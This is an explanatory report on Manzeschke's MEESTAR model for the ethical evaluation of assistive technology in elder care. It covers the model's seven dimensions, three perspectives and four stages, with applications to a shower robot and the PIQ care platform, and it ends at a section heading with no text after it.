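# Arne Manzeschke's MEESTAR model: seven ethical dimensions, four stages of sensitivity and three perspectives

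## What MEESTAR is for and what to settle before using it

MEESTAR is a procedure for finding and rating the ethical problems of assistive technology. The name is a German acronym for "model for the ethical evaluation of socio-technical arrangements". A socio-technical arrangement is a technical system together with the people, roles and institutions that use it or are affected by it. A group, usually in a workshop, works through one concrete case under seven ethical headings. The group produces a structured account of the arrangement's ethical problems and how serious they are, along with some first ideas about what to change.

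MEESTAR rates only a system's ethical problems. The study that introduced the model, *Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme* (Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues, 2013), starts from the minimal requirement that assistive systems should do little or no harm. Even a little harm is acceptable only if the people affected agree to it and a benefit outweighs it. The ratings therefore run from neutral downwards, and a group cannot use a system's advantages to cancel a problem it has found. Judging whether a system is worth having on balance requires a second assessment.

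The study ran from January to October 2012, while Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research was funding a programme on age-appropriate assistive systems, technology that helps older people live at home longer (also called "ambient assisted living"). Manzeschke (2015), in *Ethische Herausforderungen technologischen Wandels*, dates the programme to 2011 and suspects that its new emphasis on social aspects was partly due to the modest success of earlier, more purely technical efforts. The team drew on projects the ministry was already funding, interviews and focus groups, and ethical theory. According to Grüber and Loevskaya (2020), who review seven such instruments in *Instrumente für die ethische Reflexion über Technik im Alter*, the ministry prescribed three of MEESTAR's seven dimensions and the team identified the other four. They also call MEESTAR the best known of the instruments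 and the one research projects use most often.

Arne Manzeschke led the work. His collaborators were Karsten Weber, a professor of technology studies in Cottbus; Elisabeth Rother, a colleague of Manzeschke's in Munich; and Heiner Fangerau, then either head of the institute for the history, theory and ethics of medicine in Ulm or a professor there. Manzeschke, born in Hamburg in 1962, is a Protestant theologian and pastor. *Manzeschke, Arne 1962-*, an entry in the theology database IxTheo, lists him as professor of anthropology and ethics at the Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg. He has since worked on robots in old age, in the talk *Assistenz, Beziehung, Cooperation* (2019), and on human-machine relations more widely, in *ADMIRE* (2026). The four published their results as a brochure in January 2013. The English edition, *Ethical questions in the area of age appropriate assisting systems*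 (2015), also appears under the model's name, as *Model for the Ethical Evaluation of Socio-technical Arrangements* (2015).

### Why the arrangement and not the device

Suppose a woman of 84 with early dementia lives alone, and a sensor in her hallway reports falls. Whether this is troubling depends only partly on the sensor, because the same hardware can be used in different ways. The alarm might go to a neighbour who has a key and has agreed to come, or to a call centre that sends an ambulance for every false alarm, such as when she drops a bag. Or her daughter might be able to look up her movements at any hour, and the woman has forgotten this or never understood it.

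Manzeschke and colleagues base their case for the wider unit on what these systems are for. Older people use them to improve their own daily lives, while relatives and nurses use them to care for those people, so the systems have at least two sets of users, and what relieves one may not suit the other. The setting also matters, because a home is where a person lives, meets others and keeps the memories that help make them who they are. The researchers warn against treating it merely as accommodation to equip.

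Modern technology usually combines machines, processes and several people in one action. When each person does only a part, it can also be hard to say who is responsible for the whole. Inspecting the sensor alone would not reveal this problem. The study borrows the phrase "dilution of responsibility" for it and insists that the people responsible remain identifiable. Manzeschke also warns that someone who looks only at the sensor or the mobility app can miss how the arrangement as a whole subjects people to a regime of security and control.

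A drawback of this choice is that a manufacturer cannot have a product evaluated once and apply the result to every household, because each household is a different arrangement.

### Why evaluate early, and then again

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, people can still change it fairly easily, but they can hardly foresee its effects and so do not know what to change. Later they can see the effects, but by then the technology is part of routines, contracts and infrastructure, and altering or withdrawing it is close to impossible. Manzeschke and colleagues treat this dilemma as a basic condition of their work. They therefore warn ethicists against presenting scenarios so alarming that they stop all development, and against approving a change without having thought it through.

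The dilemma is a reason to start evaluating early, when a finding can still alter the design, and equally a reason to repeat the evaluation later, because early findings are partly guesswork. Grüber and Loevskaya likewise observe that earlier reflection leaves more room to shape the technology but is unavoidably more abstract. Repeating the evaluation doesn't resolve the dilemma, since the second round may well find a problem that is by then too expensive to fix. But evaluators can keep options open in the first round, for instance by insisting on a system made of modules that people can add or remove.

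People change as well as technology, and in old age they may change quickly. The woman with the fall sensor may be able to cancel a false alarm today but not in a year. For users with dementia, the study suggests systems that offer graduated degrees of assistance, with continuing evaluation of whether the assistance still fits the self-determination the person has left. A single workshop before installation could not provide that continuing evaluation.

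Manzeschke and colleagues meant MEESTAR to accompany development, and Manzeschke would ideally embed it in the whole process from research to use. But Grüber and Loevskaya found that projects generally apply it to technology that already exists, and Collingridge expected change to be hardest at that stage.

### The three axes and the guiding questions

The model has three axes. The first holds seven dimensions: care, self-determination, safety, justice, privacy, participation and self-understanding. The second holds four stages of ethical sensitivity, from I (harmless) to IV (to be rejected), and the third holds three perspectives: individual, organizational and societal. The word "level" can be ambiguous in published accounts. The German study uses both *Perspektiven* and *Ebenen* (levels) for the third axis, and it calls the stages *Stufen*, which a translator can also render as "levels".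 So "level three" may mean a serious problem in one paper and the societal perspective in another. The study also refers to the third axis once as a third "dimension" of the matrix.

Six questions guide the work. In paraphrase, Manzeschke and colleagues put them like this:

- Is the use of this particular assistive system ethically questionable or harmless?
- What specifically ethical challenges arise from using one or more such systems?
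- Can anyone reduce these problems or remove them altogether, and if so, how?
- Is anything about the system's use so questionable that nobody should install or use it at all?
- Has use brought up new and unexpected problems that nobody could foresee while planning the system?
- Which features and functions need particular attention from an ethical point of view?

Manzeschke later folds the fourth question into the first, so an account that lists five has not necessarily left anything out.

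The fourth question is useful only if "no" is a possible answer. A project team that has already promised its funder a working system may find it hard to say no, so it helps to establish before the start whether anyone present has the authority to stop or postpone the introduction. The fifth question can't be answered until people have used the system, so a group that meets during development can only leave it open and set a date to return to it.

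### What the group must know beforehand

A MEESTAR evaluation starts from a scenario, the concrete case to be evaluated. Under the study's formula, the scenario must specify a person, their social surroundings, their need for assistance, and the combination of people and technology that is to meet it. "Older people who fall" is too vague to rate. The 84-year-old woman is nearly specific enough, but the group would still have to know how far her dementia has progressed, what she wants, and who visits her.

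Manzeschke and colleagues then name details without which the ratings mean little: financing, reliability, the kind and extent of the data transferred, and how helpers are organized. They leave the list open and explain it only briefly, but other parts of the study show why each item is included.

Who gets the system depends on how it is financed. In 2013, German health and care insurers were reluctant to commit themselves, and according to the economic study that ran alongside the ethical one, households would probably have to pay for the products themselves at first. Under those conditions, Manzeschke and colleagues expected people with little money, education or social support to be poorly served. German social law also provided for full support under the rules for disabled people, while long-term care insurance covered only part of the cost, so two people with the same need could face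 very different bills for the same device. A group working in another country or at a later date has to find out which financing rules apply to it.

To judge a system's reliability, the group needs to know the failure rate on its data sheet and also what happens to the person when the power or the network fails, or when she presses the wrong button. According to the study, thinly populated regions often lack fast data networks, so a system that works well in a city may be a weak safeguard in a village.

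Manzeschke considers it characteristic of these systems to link previously separate areas of life. For example, someone's consumption and movement habits can be combined with their health data and current medication. Besides listing the sensors, a group therefore has to trace which data goes where, who can see it, and what they can combine it with. It should also find out whether the user has consented and was able to, or who has consented on their behalf.

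The network of helpers is probably the easiest item to overlook, since it appears in no technical specification. The study's best example is "instant care", a plan to send carers to older people at short notice. Providers did not expect to have enough staff and were preparing to bring in informal helpers. But the people who can come at any time are mostly those with little or no paid work, and according to the study, there is a danger that the care of vulnerable people will fall to others who are just as vulnerable. The plans may not relieve professional staff either, because many of them needed a lot of personnel and some would also need maintenance workers.

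Someone who sells a system will judge it differently from someone who lives with it, and the study requires evaluators to disclose their own standpoint and make sure others are heard. Because the ratings hold only for a limited period, the group should write down the date and the version of the system it is evaluating. Where it doesn't know something, for example because the developers have not yet chosen a provider to receive the alarms, it is better to record the gap than to assume the most convenient answer.

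### The guidelines are a separate product

The same study produced 15 ethical guidelines, which are easy to confuse with the model. The guidelines state what assistive systems in general should be like. Manzeschke describes them as addressed mainly to those who develop and sell the technology, whereas the model is for examining concrete cases. The first guideline, on self-determination, includes the demand that users should in principle be able to switch a system off themselves. Under the ninth, clear and binding rules should establish who is liable when a system malfunctions. Under the thirteenth, users should be able to leave the contract and should have a thorough trial run before committing themselves long term.

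A developer can follow all of these guidelines and still have an ethical problem in a given home. An off switch respects the wishes of most users, but if a woman switches off her hallway sensor at night and forgets she has done so, the group has to discuss the switch and can't settle the question from the guidelines. The guidelines are more useful before the evaluation, to check the design for obvious omissions, and after it, as a source of possible remedies. Manzeschke and colleagues offer them as a proposal and invite corrections.

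Grüber and Loevskaya describe a project on technology for people with dementia that used MEESTAR to draw up its own guidelines. They suspect that the project used MEESTAR as a kind of checklist.

### Limits its authors set

Manzeschke and colleagues rule out a numerical result. The discussion can include figures, such as costs or the frequency of false alarms, but the outcome is qualitative. Although the stages are numbered, an average across the seven dimensions would have no meaning in the model and could hide a single stage IV finding behind six harmless ones. Manzeschke and colleagues write that the whole system will receive one overall stage only in the rarest cases, and that the result usually shows where conflicts lie and which dimensions they concern.

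MEESTAR ratings are also not meant to be valid in general or for all time. A change in the person's surroundings or abilities, in the technology or in politics can overturn a rating, and the group then has to renegotiate the balance between competing values. The model therefore cannot support a certificate that a product has "passed MEESTAR".

Evaluators using MEESTAR should also consider the actual case without comparing it with a hypothetical alternative. This keeps the discussion on the facts and prevents a developer from excusing every defect by pointing to something worse. But for many older people, the main question is how the system compares with the alternative. In discussing privacy, the study notes that a person who stays at home under observation gives up some self-determination but may still have more of it than in a care home. A group that follows the model to the letter will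 record the loss of privacy but will have to weigh it against the care home outside the evaluation.

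## Finding the ethical problems with the seven dimensions

A group using MEESTAR treats the seven dimensions as headings when looking for problems in its scenario. Manzeschke and colleagues drew them partly from ethical theory and partly from qualitative interviews. According to Grüber and Loevskaya's review for the Berlin institute IMEW, the research ministry prescribed three of them: care, safety and participation. The list therefore partly reflects a funder's priorities, and its origin doesn't show that it is complete.

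The dimensions help a group find and sort ethical problems. Strenge and Schack (2019), whose *AWOSE* process for software development begins with MEESTAR, stress that nobody should treat the dimensions as guidelines for deriving judgments. They see the main benefit in the ideas and discussion that the headings prompt, and only a secondary one in having the results sorted. Manzeschke and colleagues supply two to four questions for each dimension. Most of these have no general answer, so a group should use them to look for problems in its own scenario.

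### What each dimension covers

The 84-year-old woman with the fall sensor can serve as the example throughout. She and all the details about her below are invented.

The German word for care, *Fürsorge*, recalls Christian charity, but also helpers who are less selfless than they look, and paternalism, the attitude of someone who assumes they know what is good for another person. Manzeschke and colleagues prefer the meaning that feminist ethics and nursing ethics gave to the English word "care". Care in this sense means taking over worry, decisions and responsibility only as far as the other person can no longer manage them, and in a way that supports that person's self-determination. Technology can be part of such care, and some people may prefer it to a human helper in situations they find embarrassing. The researchers ask how much dependence is acceptable, and at what point well-meant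 care becomes paternalism. If an alarm prompts the daughter to phone and ask whether her mother wants help, she is caring for her, but if she uses the sensor to stop her mother from walking about at night, she is probably being paternalistic.

Manzeschke's definition of self-determination follows the debate about the rights of disabled people: a person sets her own goals in life and gets support, where necessary, in pursuing them. In everyday speech, the word often means the greatest possible freedom to decide and act, which would suggest that anyone who needs help has already lost some of it. Two of the study's questions are how to support people who no longer clearly meet the usual criteria for making their own decisions, and what to do when treating someone as self-determined conflicts with her claim to care. The second problem is easy to overlook because "it was her own decision" sounds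 respectful even when it is an excuse for leaving someone without help. If the woman agreed to the sensor in spring but by autumn no longer knows what it does, her old consent does not settle the matter, and the group has to work out how she can still have a say.

The German word for the third dimension, *Sicherheit*, covers both safety and security, and Manzeschke and colleagues concede that it has no sharply defined core. For assistive systems, it mainly means protecting people from harm, for example by calling for help in an emergency. The home itself should also be safe to operate, so that nobody is hurt when the resident presses the wrong button or a component fails.

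A person can feel safer while her actual safety stays the same. The woman may sleep better because the sensor's green light is on, although the sensor covers only the hallway and she is more likely to fall in the bathroom. The researchers ask how to judge such a case. They also count the carers' sense of safety, which probably influences whether anyone uses the system at all. A group should not dismiss these feelings as illusion. Manzeschke connects them with familiarity and trust, and he wants evaluators to take a person's need to feel safe seriously even if she can no longer weigh the risks. People who rely on technology may also stop looking after themselves and lose abilities they still have.

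Under justice, the main questions are who gets access to assistive systems and who pays how much. People who disagree about a price may really be disagreeing about how a society should share the costs of health care, and Manzeschke and colleagues distinguish three models:

- In the market or libertarian model, people buy the services they want and can afford, and anyone without suitable private insurance gets nothing.
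- In the liberal-egalitarian model, a shared insurance system makes up for disadvantages that people did not bring on themselves, and the community pays for those who lack the income.
- In the communitarian model, need also counts, but the community considers some ways of living better than others and actively supports those.

Under the first model, the woman would have to pay for the sensor herself. Under the second, she would receive it because she needs it. Under the third, she might receive it because her community thinks that people should grow old at home.

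Justice between generations complicates the choice of how to pay for assistive systems. If the systems add to the costs of a shared insurance scheme, younger people will carry more of the burden. If they are sold privately to spare younger people, older people with little money will lose access unless politicians take further measures. For Manzeschke, justice also means doing right by the individual in her particular situation, which a fair distribution does not guarantee.

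Many groups will probably reduce privacy to data protection. Grüber and Loevskaya observe that legal questions about data have tended to overshadow or even replace ethical discussion, especially since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. For Manzeschke and colleagues, control over data is only one aspect of privacy. They understand privacy as a protected sphere in which people can behave as they wish and plan their lives without coercion, as long as they respect the rights of others. It includes solitude and intimacy with family or friends, and gives people room to rest, reflect and be creative. Even if no data leaves the flat, the woman may stop playing with her grandchild on the hallway floor because the sensor might report a fall.

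Assistive systems almost always process sensitive personal data, and developers want them to be unobtrusive. People may also find it hard, then, to give informed consent to something they barely notice. The study's questions cover the privacy of people with cognitive impairments and cultural differences in what counts as private, since a system may suit one household and offend another.

In the study, participation means having the access, rights and goods needed to live as a human being among others, which is more than having company or something to do. The idea comes from the debate about disability, and German social law has since extended it to people with age-related limitations. It covers legal inclusion, actual involvement in social life and a place in practical processes such as work. Because most older people no longer work, Manzeschke and colleagues ask what participation remains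 open to them and what kind they want. They also ask which forms of participation a system is supposed to promote, which it actually promotes and which it hinders. The sensor may allow the woman to go on living among her neighbours, but if her daughter now checks an app instead of visiting, the woman has lost some of her contact with other people.

Grüber and Loevskaya find the descriptions of the dimensions demanding, and give self-understanding as an example. This dimension concerns how people see and value themselves, which depends partly on whether others acknowledge or disregard their illness or age, and on ideas of what is "normal" or "healthy". Someone may feel well while a doctor considers her ill, which puts her under pressure to reconcile the two views.

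Manzeschke and colleagues pay particular attention to medicalization, the spread of medical interpretations to parts of life that people used to understand in other ways. Doctors may come to diagnose ordinary signs of ageing as disorders, or treat harmless ones because they bother someone. Predictive tests can produce "healthy sick" people, who have no symptoms but expect to fall ill soon. In this view, old age is mostly decline, and technical help can seem the obvious response. They point out that philosophers and theologians now working on ageing largely do not share this view. They ask what social pressure it creates, and whether technology for older people sets norms for how to be old. Each time the woman passes the sensor, she may think of herself as someone who falls, even if she has always seen herself as able to get about on her own.

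### When dimensions conflict

The dimensions may conflict with one another. Manzeschke and colleagues give the example of a strong emphasis on care, which can intrude on a person's privacy and self-determination in ways she does not want. People who look after someone from a distance need to know how she is doing, and the more they know, the less privacy she has. If they act on what they know, they may override what she would have decided. More sensors in the woman's bedroom and bathroom would shorten the time she might spend lying on the floor after a fall, but they would also let her daughter follow her movements all night.

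The study does not rank the dimensions, so a group should record the extra sensors under each dimension they affect. Listing them only under safety would hide the loss of privacy.

### Trying the list on a shower robot

Manzeschke and his co-authors had mainly sensor-based monitoring in mind. *A robotic shower system* (Klein and Schlömer, 2017) applies the dimensions to a machine that washes a naked person. The European project I-SUPPORT was developing a shower with a motorized chair and a soft robotic arm, which users could control by voice, gesture or remote control. Klein and Schlömer, of the Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences, adapted MEESTAR to test their assumption that the seven dimensions would not be equally important for such a system and that other issues might be crucial.

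The researchers held four focus groups with 14 older people and nine professional carers. The first group consisted of older people living in their own homes, the second of carers, and the third of nursing-home residents and staff. These participants saw a computer image of the shower and a non-working mock-up, discussed them, and then each received three sticky dots to place on the dimensions they considered most important. After a workshop with one of MEESTAR's developers, the researchers added a fourth group of nursing-home residents to discuss what the dimensions meant for the shower and how serious the problems were. The older people rated the system at stage II, ethically sensitive but manageable in practice, on every dimension.

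The dots from the first three groups fell as follows. (The English-language study uses "autonomy" for self-determination and "self-conception" for self-understanding.)

| Dimension | 11 older people | 9 carers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Safety | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Privacy | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Self-understanding | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Justice | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Care | 4 | 1 | 5 |
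| Participation | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With so few people, the totals mean little, but the columns differ strikingly. No carer chose self-understanding, and only one dot for justice came from an older person. The carers wanted the technology to be available to everyone who needs it, and some participants worried that it would be used to save on staff. If Klein and Schlömer had asked only one of the two groups, they could easily have concluded that one of these dimensions hardly matters.

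The dot counts are also a poor guide to what people would insist on. Older people gave safety only three dots but treated it as indispensable in discussion. Perhaps they took it for granted and gave their dots to things they thought less certain. If a group uses dots to save time, a low score is not a good reason to drop a dimension.

Two themes came up that have no heading of their own in MEESTAR. One was choice. Participants wanted to decide when to shower and for how long, whether to use the robot at all, and even what colour it should be. Klein and Schlömer tie choice closely to autonomy, so choice is arguably a more concrete name for self-determination rather than a gap in the list.

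The other theme, relationships, is harder to assign to a dimension. Some older people preferred the robot because it would let them wash in private, which fits the suspicion of Manzeschke and colleagues that people may want technical help with embarrassing tasks. Others preferred a human being. The carers explained that while showering someone, they also talk to a person who may see nobody else that day, encourage her to do what she still can, such as washing her own face, and check her skin for early signs of pressure sores. All of this could end if a robot took over the shower. In principle the topic belongs under care, which Manzeschke and colleagues describe as involving a relationship between people. Although all the groups discussed relationships, care received only five dots, so participants apparently did not connect the topic with that heading.

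The wording may be part of the problem. Although the researchers explained the dimensions in simple language, the facilitators felt that the definitions blurred as the sessions went on, because the terms are not everyday words. Under self-understanding, for instance, participants talked about easy operation, the pleasure of controlling the device, and friendly colours that would not stigmatize the user. These topics are quite different from the medicalization of old age. The sessions also lasted three hours, which was too tiring for some participants.

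### Whether these are the right seven

Karsten Weber, one of the model's four authors, has acknowledged a more basic problem. According to Strenge and Schack, he thinks that the preset dimensions, together with people's preconceptions about what the words mean, might influence participants' judgment. Someone who sees the heading "privacy" may look for cameras and miss the woman who no longer sits on her own floor. Weber suggests that a project could work out its own dimensions with value-sensitive design, an approach developed by Batya Friedman and colleagues. The project team would identify the people a technology affects, the benefits and harms for each of them, and the values involved. But he notes that many projects may lack the resources for this.

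An easier option is to let participants add their own terms. Grüber and Loevskaya describe a project by Kiemel and Brukamp in which workshop participants named help, quality of life, data protection, equality and avoiding harm, and the researchers then assigned these terms to the seven dimensions. This lets participants raise concerns that the list has not suggested to them, although a new term may lose its distinct meaning when it is assigned to an existing dimension. Strenge and Schack keep the seven dimensions as a default and advise adjusting them when a system differs greatly from the assistive technology for which they were made.

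Weber's *Extended Model for Ethical Evaluation* (2018) presents a successor, MEESTAR2, which evaluators can also use for other technologies. According to Klein and Schlömer, Weber stresses in his work on the extended model that the dimensions may differ in importance or conflict, and he declines to assign MEESTAR to any one ethical theory. In the shower study, self-determination and safety together received about half of the dots, which suggests that the dimensions do differ in importance.

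Another objection is that the dimensions overlap. The daughter's access to the sensor data, for example, could belong under care, privacy or self-determination. Strenge and Schack accept this but do not think it makes the model less useful, because arguing about where a problem belongs leads people to examine it more closely. They add that everyone understands words like "privacy" and "justice" slightly differently and that morality changes over time, so sharper definitions would not remove the difficulty. They suggest inviting a large and varied enough group instead. This is a good defence of using the list to find problems, but it is less convincing when someone counts problems per dimension or compares two evaluations, since two groups may file the same problem under different headings.

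Strenge and Schack also object that MEESTAR deals with people's wellbeing and does not explicitly cover animals, plants or the environment. They recommend widening the analysis to include how sustainably a system is produced, operated and maintained. In their view, sustainability matters as much for the long-term development of human societies as for the ecosystem.

Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 248 publications in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* and identified at least 60 broad ethical aspects, though they caution that much of the debate is still speculative. In this report's own comparison, MEESTAR's seven dimensions readily cover hazards such as lost privacy and social isolation, but none points directly to deception about a robot's affection, gaps in responsibility, ecological damage or the fear that people who leave care to robots will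 have fewer chances to learn compassion. The review also covers opportunities, such as relief for overworked carers, which MEESTAR is designed to leave out.

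## Rating each problem from three perspectives and on four stages

When a group has found a problem under one of the seven dimensions, it considers it from the individual, organizational and societal perspectives and assigns it one of the four stages. Manzeschke and colleagues took the idea of several perspectives from the ethics of technology and business, where it was already common to look beyond individual action. Companies and other organizations have to answer for what they do, as individuals do. A society also has responsibilities, which it meets through political debate about how its members want to live and what rights and duties they have towards one another. The researchers also hoped that the perspectives would keep a group from looking at a problem from only one side.

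A perspective in this sense differs from a participant's own point of view. A nurse can think about what a sensor does to one resident, and the resident can have opinions about what society should pay for. The study blurs this distinction somewhat by also presenting the third axis as a way to include as many stakeholders' views as possible. Inviting a developer, a nurse and a resident's daughter does not guarantee that anyone will discuss the societal perspective.

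### Twenty-one combinations

Seven dimensions and three perspectives give 21 combinations. The group rates each one separately, and the stages may differ. For the privacy of the 84-year-old woman with the fall sensor, the group might choose stage II from the individual perspective, because she knows about the sensor and can switch it off. From the organizational perspective, it might choose stage III if the alarm company keeps a log of her movements that everyone on shift can open. From the societal perspective, it would have to ask what happens if people come to expect everyone who lives alone at 84 to have such a sensor.

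The perspectives can also conflict. When technology relieves people of everyday tasks, they may lose abilities they need to live independently. According to Manzeschke and colleagues, an individual may want this relief although it is undesirable for society, or the other way round. Assigning "self-determination" a single stage for all three perspectives would hide such a conflict.

Strenge and Schack are stricter about what a rating refers to. In their process, each rating applies to one dimension, one specified individual, organization or society, and one timeframe. The timeframe is by default the moment of the assessment, but for products with a long life they suggest also considering foreseeable developments. A reader can't later check "stage III for privacy" unless the rating also says whom it concerns and when, as in "stage III for the alarm company, as it handles data today."

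### What the four stages mean

The 2013 study defines each stage in a sentence, and Manzeschke's 2015 talk adds what a group should do about it.

| Stage | Definition by Manzeschke and colleagues | Response according to Manzeschke |
|---|---|---|
| I | The application is completely harmless from an ethical point of view. | None needed |
| II | The application is ethically sensitive, but people can take account of this in practice. | Measures such as informing users, an off switch or data protection |
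| III | The application is extremely sensitive ethically and requires either permanent attention or a decision not to introduce it. | More elaborate measures, or no introduction until there is more certainty about the risk |
| IV | The application is to be rejected from an ethical point of view. | Advice against using the system |

Manzeschke reserves stage I for cases where technology takes over a function that raised no moral concerns before and is not expected to raise any now. An automatic hallway light might qualify, as long as it does not record who walks past.

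Stage III leaves the most room for different responses. Of two groups that assign a system this stage, one may install it under constant supervision while the other sets the project aside. Manzeschke adds that the choice of measures depends partly on marginal utility, meaning how much protection each further measure would bring. A group that records "III" should therefore also record which response it has chosen and, if it has chosen supervision, who will still be supervising the system in three years.

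A single stage IV rating need not rule out the whole system, since it may concern one function that the developers can leave out. The group then has to ask whether the remaining system is still worth installing.

### Where the scale came from

The scale was first made for genetic engineering. Manzeschke and Rother worked at a Munich institute for technology, theology and natural sciences, whose members had published a seven-step model for genetic interventions in humans in 1997. In the fourth edition of *Gentechnik*, Winnacker, Rendtorff and colleagues (2002) start the model with drugs made by genetic engineering, such as those for diabetes, and end it with changes to the human species. They called it an "escalation model" because it moves from ethically harmless cases to cases they reject outright.

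Hacker, Rendtorff and colleagues (2009), in *Biomedizinische Eingriffe am Menschen*, reduced the seven steps to four:

1. Replacement therapy, for example with genetically engineered proteins
2. Gene therapy on body cells that does not affect offspring, and therapy with cells that multiply
3. Therapeutic changes to the germ line, which later generations inherit, and therapeutic cloning
4. Enhancement, including changes to the germ line meant to improve people, and reproductive cloning

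They explain that the original model was meant to calm a polarized debate by putting concrete cases between total rejection and unreserved approval.

In this scheme, the stage depends on the kind of intervention, so anyone who knows that a treatment is gene therapy on body cells can look up its stage. Manzeschke and colleagues kept the four stages but reversed the procedure. The group starts from a given situation and chooses a stage for each dimension and perspective, so the same sensor can receive any of the four. This suits a model that evaluates arrangements, but MEESTAR therefore has no standard cases to show what a typical stage II or stage III looks like, and two groups can assign the same stage to problems of quite different seriousness.

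The two fields also differ in who is responsible. Hacker and colleagues could treat the doctor as the person who acts and is responsible. No one person has that central role when a fall sensor is used at home, which probably helps explain why MEESTAR needed organizational and societal perspectives.

When the focus groups in the 2012 study rated an example application, they always used stages II to IV as well as stage I. From this and from their interviews, Manzeschke and colleagues concluded that an application in real use was rather unlikely to be rated completely harmless. However, the participants had been asked to look for ethical problems, so they were likely to find some.

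### A care platform, function by function

The project PIQ (*Pflege im Quartier*, "care in the neighbourhood") ran from 2016 to 2019 and developed a digital platform and a mobile app for people in need of care in four neighbourhoods of Gelsenkirchen. Wutzkowsky and Böckmann (2018) report its midpoint evaluation in *Using MEESTAR to Identify Ethical and Social Issues*. They applied the model after defining the system's requirements, so that the findings could still influence the design.

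Their fullest example is a function that locates the user's phone. The idea came from a user who wanted somebody to know where she was when she was out. The phone would send its position to the platform, where only authorized people could see it. The researchers expected this to make users safer, more mobile and more independent, but relatives could also use it for surveillance. The researchers identified conflicts in five dimensions: self-determination, self-understanding, privacy, safety and care.

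They then turned MEESTAR's general questions into more specific ones. The question of when care becomes paternalism led them to ask who profits from the surveillance, and whether locating someone protects that person or only reassures the relative. Specific questions like these are far easier to address through design. Users can switch the function off and authorize particular people for a particular period. Anyone who looks up a location has to give a reason, and the system logs it where the user can see it. With these safeguards, the function received a stage II rating.

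The platform's marketplace puts people in touch with volunteers and neighbours who offer help. Someone could use it to get into a vulnerable person's home, so an organization involved in the project supervises it, and nobody has to take part. The marketplace received a stage III rating, and the supervision matches the "permanent attention" this stage requires.

The team considered a third function but never built it. It would have checked the medication plan that users can import into the app for dangerous interactions between drugs and displayed a warning. A frightened user might stop taking a drug without asking a doctor, so the researchers rated the warning stage IV and left the judgement to doctors and pharmacists.

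They list eight questions in all:

| Dimension | Question in PIQ | Response | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | How can access rules be made understandable? | A short list of questions linked to preset profiles | I |
| Self-determination | How can the project obtain valid consent? | A consent discussion, with relatives or representatives if necessary | I |
| Self-determination | Who may see nursing and medical information? | Access profiles with simple and detailed settings | I |
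| Safety | Could a drug-interaction warning unsettle users? | Not built | IV |
| Safety | Could someone abuse the marketplace? | Supervision, optional participation | III |
| Safety | Could the location function restrict freedom? | Off switch, logging, stated reasons | II |
| Self-understanding | Could users become dependent on the system? | Further evaluation | None |
| Self-understanding | Could it change how users behave? | Further evaluation | None |

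The last two questions have no stage, which does not mean they are at stage I. Leaving them open was more honest than guessing. The researchers did rate the location function at stage II, although they had listed self-understanding among the dimensions it affects and had asked how surveillance changes behaviour. That rating is therefore more provisional than it looks. The table also does not give a perspective for any rating, so readers cannot tell whether the marketplace is at stage III for the person who opens her door, for the supervising organization or for both.

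### Before or after the remedy

It is also unclear whether PIQ's stages describe a function before or after the team has dealt with the problem. Obtaining consent from someone with cognitive impairments is hardly "completely harmless" in itself, so its stage I rating makes sense only if the consent discussion has already taken place and worked. The team had not found a remedy for the drug warning, so its stage IV rating must describe the function without one. The location function's rating could describe it before or after safeguards were added. Wutzkowsky and Böckmann quote the English wording of stage II, under which the sensitivity can "in practice be compensated for", which fits both a function that still needs safeguards and one that has them.

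The ambiguity comes partly from the model, because stages II and III describe a problem and its treatment in the same sentence. The translation adds slightly to the ambiguity. The German wording is only that people can take account of the sensitivity, and someone can take account of a problem without compensating for it.

An evaluator has to say whether a rating describes the system with or without a safeguard. If a later developer sees stage II next to the location function and removes the log to save storage, the rating no longer applies if it was made with the log in place. Conversely, someone who treats a rating made before the safeguard was added as final will think the system is worse than it is. The simplest solution is to record both stages and name the safeguard, for example "III without supervision, II with supervision by the neighbourhood association". This also shows how much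 depends on the association.

Although the warning in PIQ received a stage IV rating, Wutzkowsky and Böckmann write that they will not implement it until they find an acceptable solution that makes it harmless. This is close to Manzeschke's description of stage III, where a group holds a function back until it knows more. A reader who sees only the stage number could conclude that the team had rejected such warnings for good.

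### Harm without benefit

Manzeschke and colleagues accept minor harm only with consent and a greater benefit. This rule is hard to apply because the scale has no positive stage where a group could record the benefit. Stages III and IV also include advice about whether to use the system, so a group can decide to reject it without discussing what anyone would lose.

For example, PIQ wanted to include medication plans partly to reveal dangerous drug interactions. Leaving out the drug warning means that no user will panic at it and stop taking her heart medication, but an interaction her doctor has overlooked may also go unnoticed. The stage IV rating reflects only the risk of panic, so it can't show on its own whether the team was right.

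Benefits should be left out at first because a care service's savings could otherwise outweigh a woman's loss of privacy, even if she gains nothing from them. The study's rule does not specify whose benefit may justify a harm, although the study later calls for any weighing of who is relieved and who is burdened to be transparent and agreed among those involved.

They write that users of the model should not offset benefits "directly", which still allows users to weigh benefits afterwards. The scale and the rule are compatible if a group reserves stage IV for harms that neither consent nor benefit could justify, and assigns stage II or III to harms that might be acceptable on balance. The study does not state this explicitly, so a group that reads it this way should say so. Strenge and Schack consider the omission of benefits a limitation of MEESTAR and weigh them in a later step of their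 own design process. In PIQ, the researchers compared risks and benefits before choosing their solutions, so benefits may well have influenced the stages they assigned anyway.

### When the group disagrees

Manzeschke expects workshop participants to reach a shared judgement. Strenge and Schack point out that the original publications have no rule for what to do if they don't, and that choosing one is itself an ethical question. Strenge and Schack first try to reach a consensus through discussion. If that fails, they adopt the most severe rating any member chose.

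The rule protects a minority. If nine developers consider the night-time log harmless and one older woman finds it degrading, her rating stands. In an average or a majority vote, the developers would have outweighed her, though she may be the only person present who knows what being watched at night is like.

On the other hand, the rule makes severe ratings more likely as the group grows, and Strenge and Schack also recommend large and varied groups. If each of ten members had an independent one-in-ten chance of choosing stage IV, at least one would do so in about 65 per cent of cases. Real members influence one another, so this figure is only an illustration. A single member can in effect veto a function, but the most severe rating is not always the most cautious choice, because leaving a function out can also hurt people, as the drug warning shows.

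A group can keep the rule and avoid some of this by recording the other ratings and the reasons for them. "Stage IV, one member; stage II, nine members" is much more useful to a project team than "stage IV", and it shows whose objection they have to answer.

### When a rating expires

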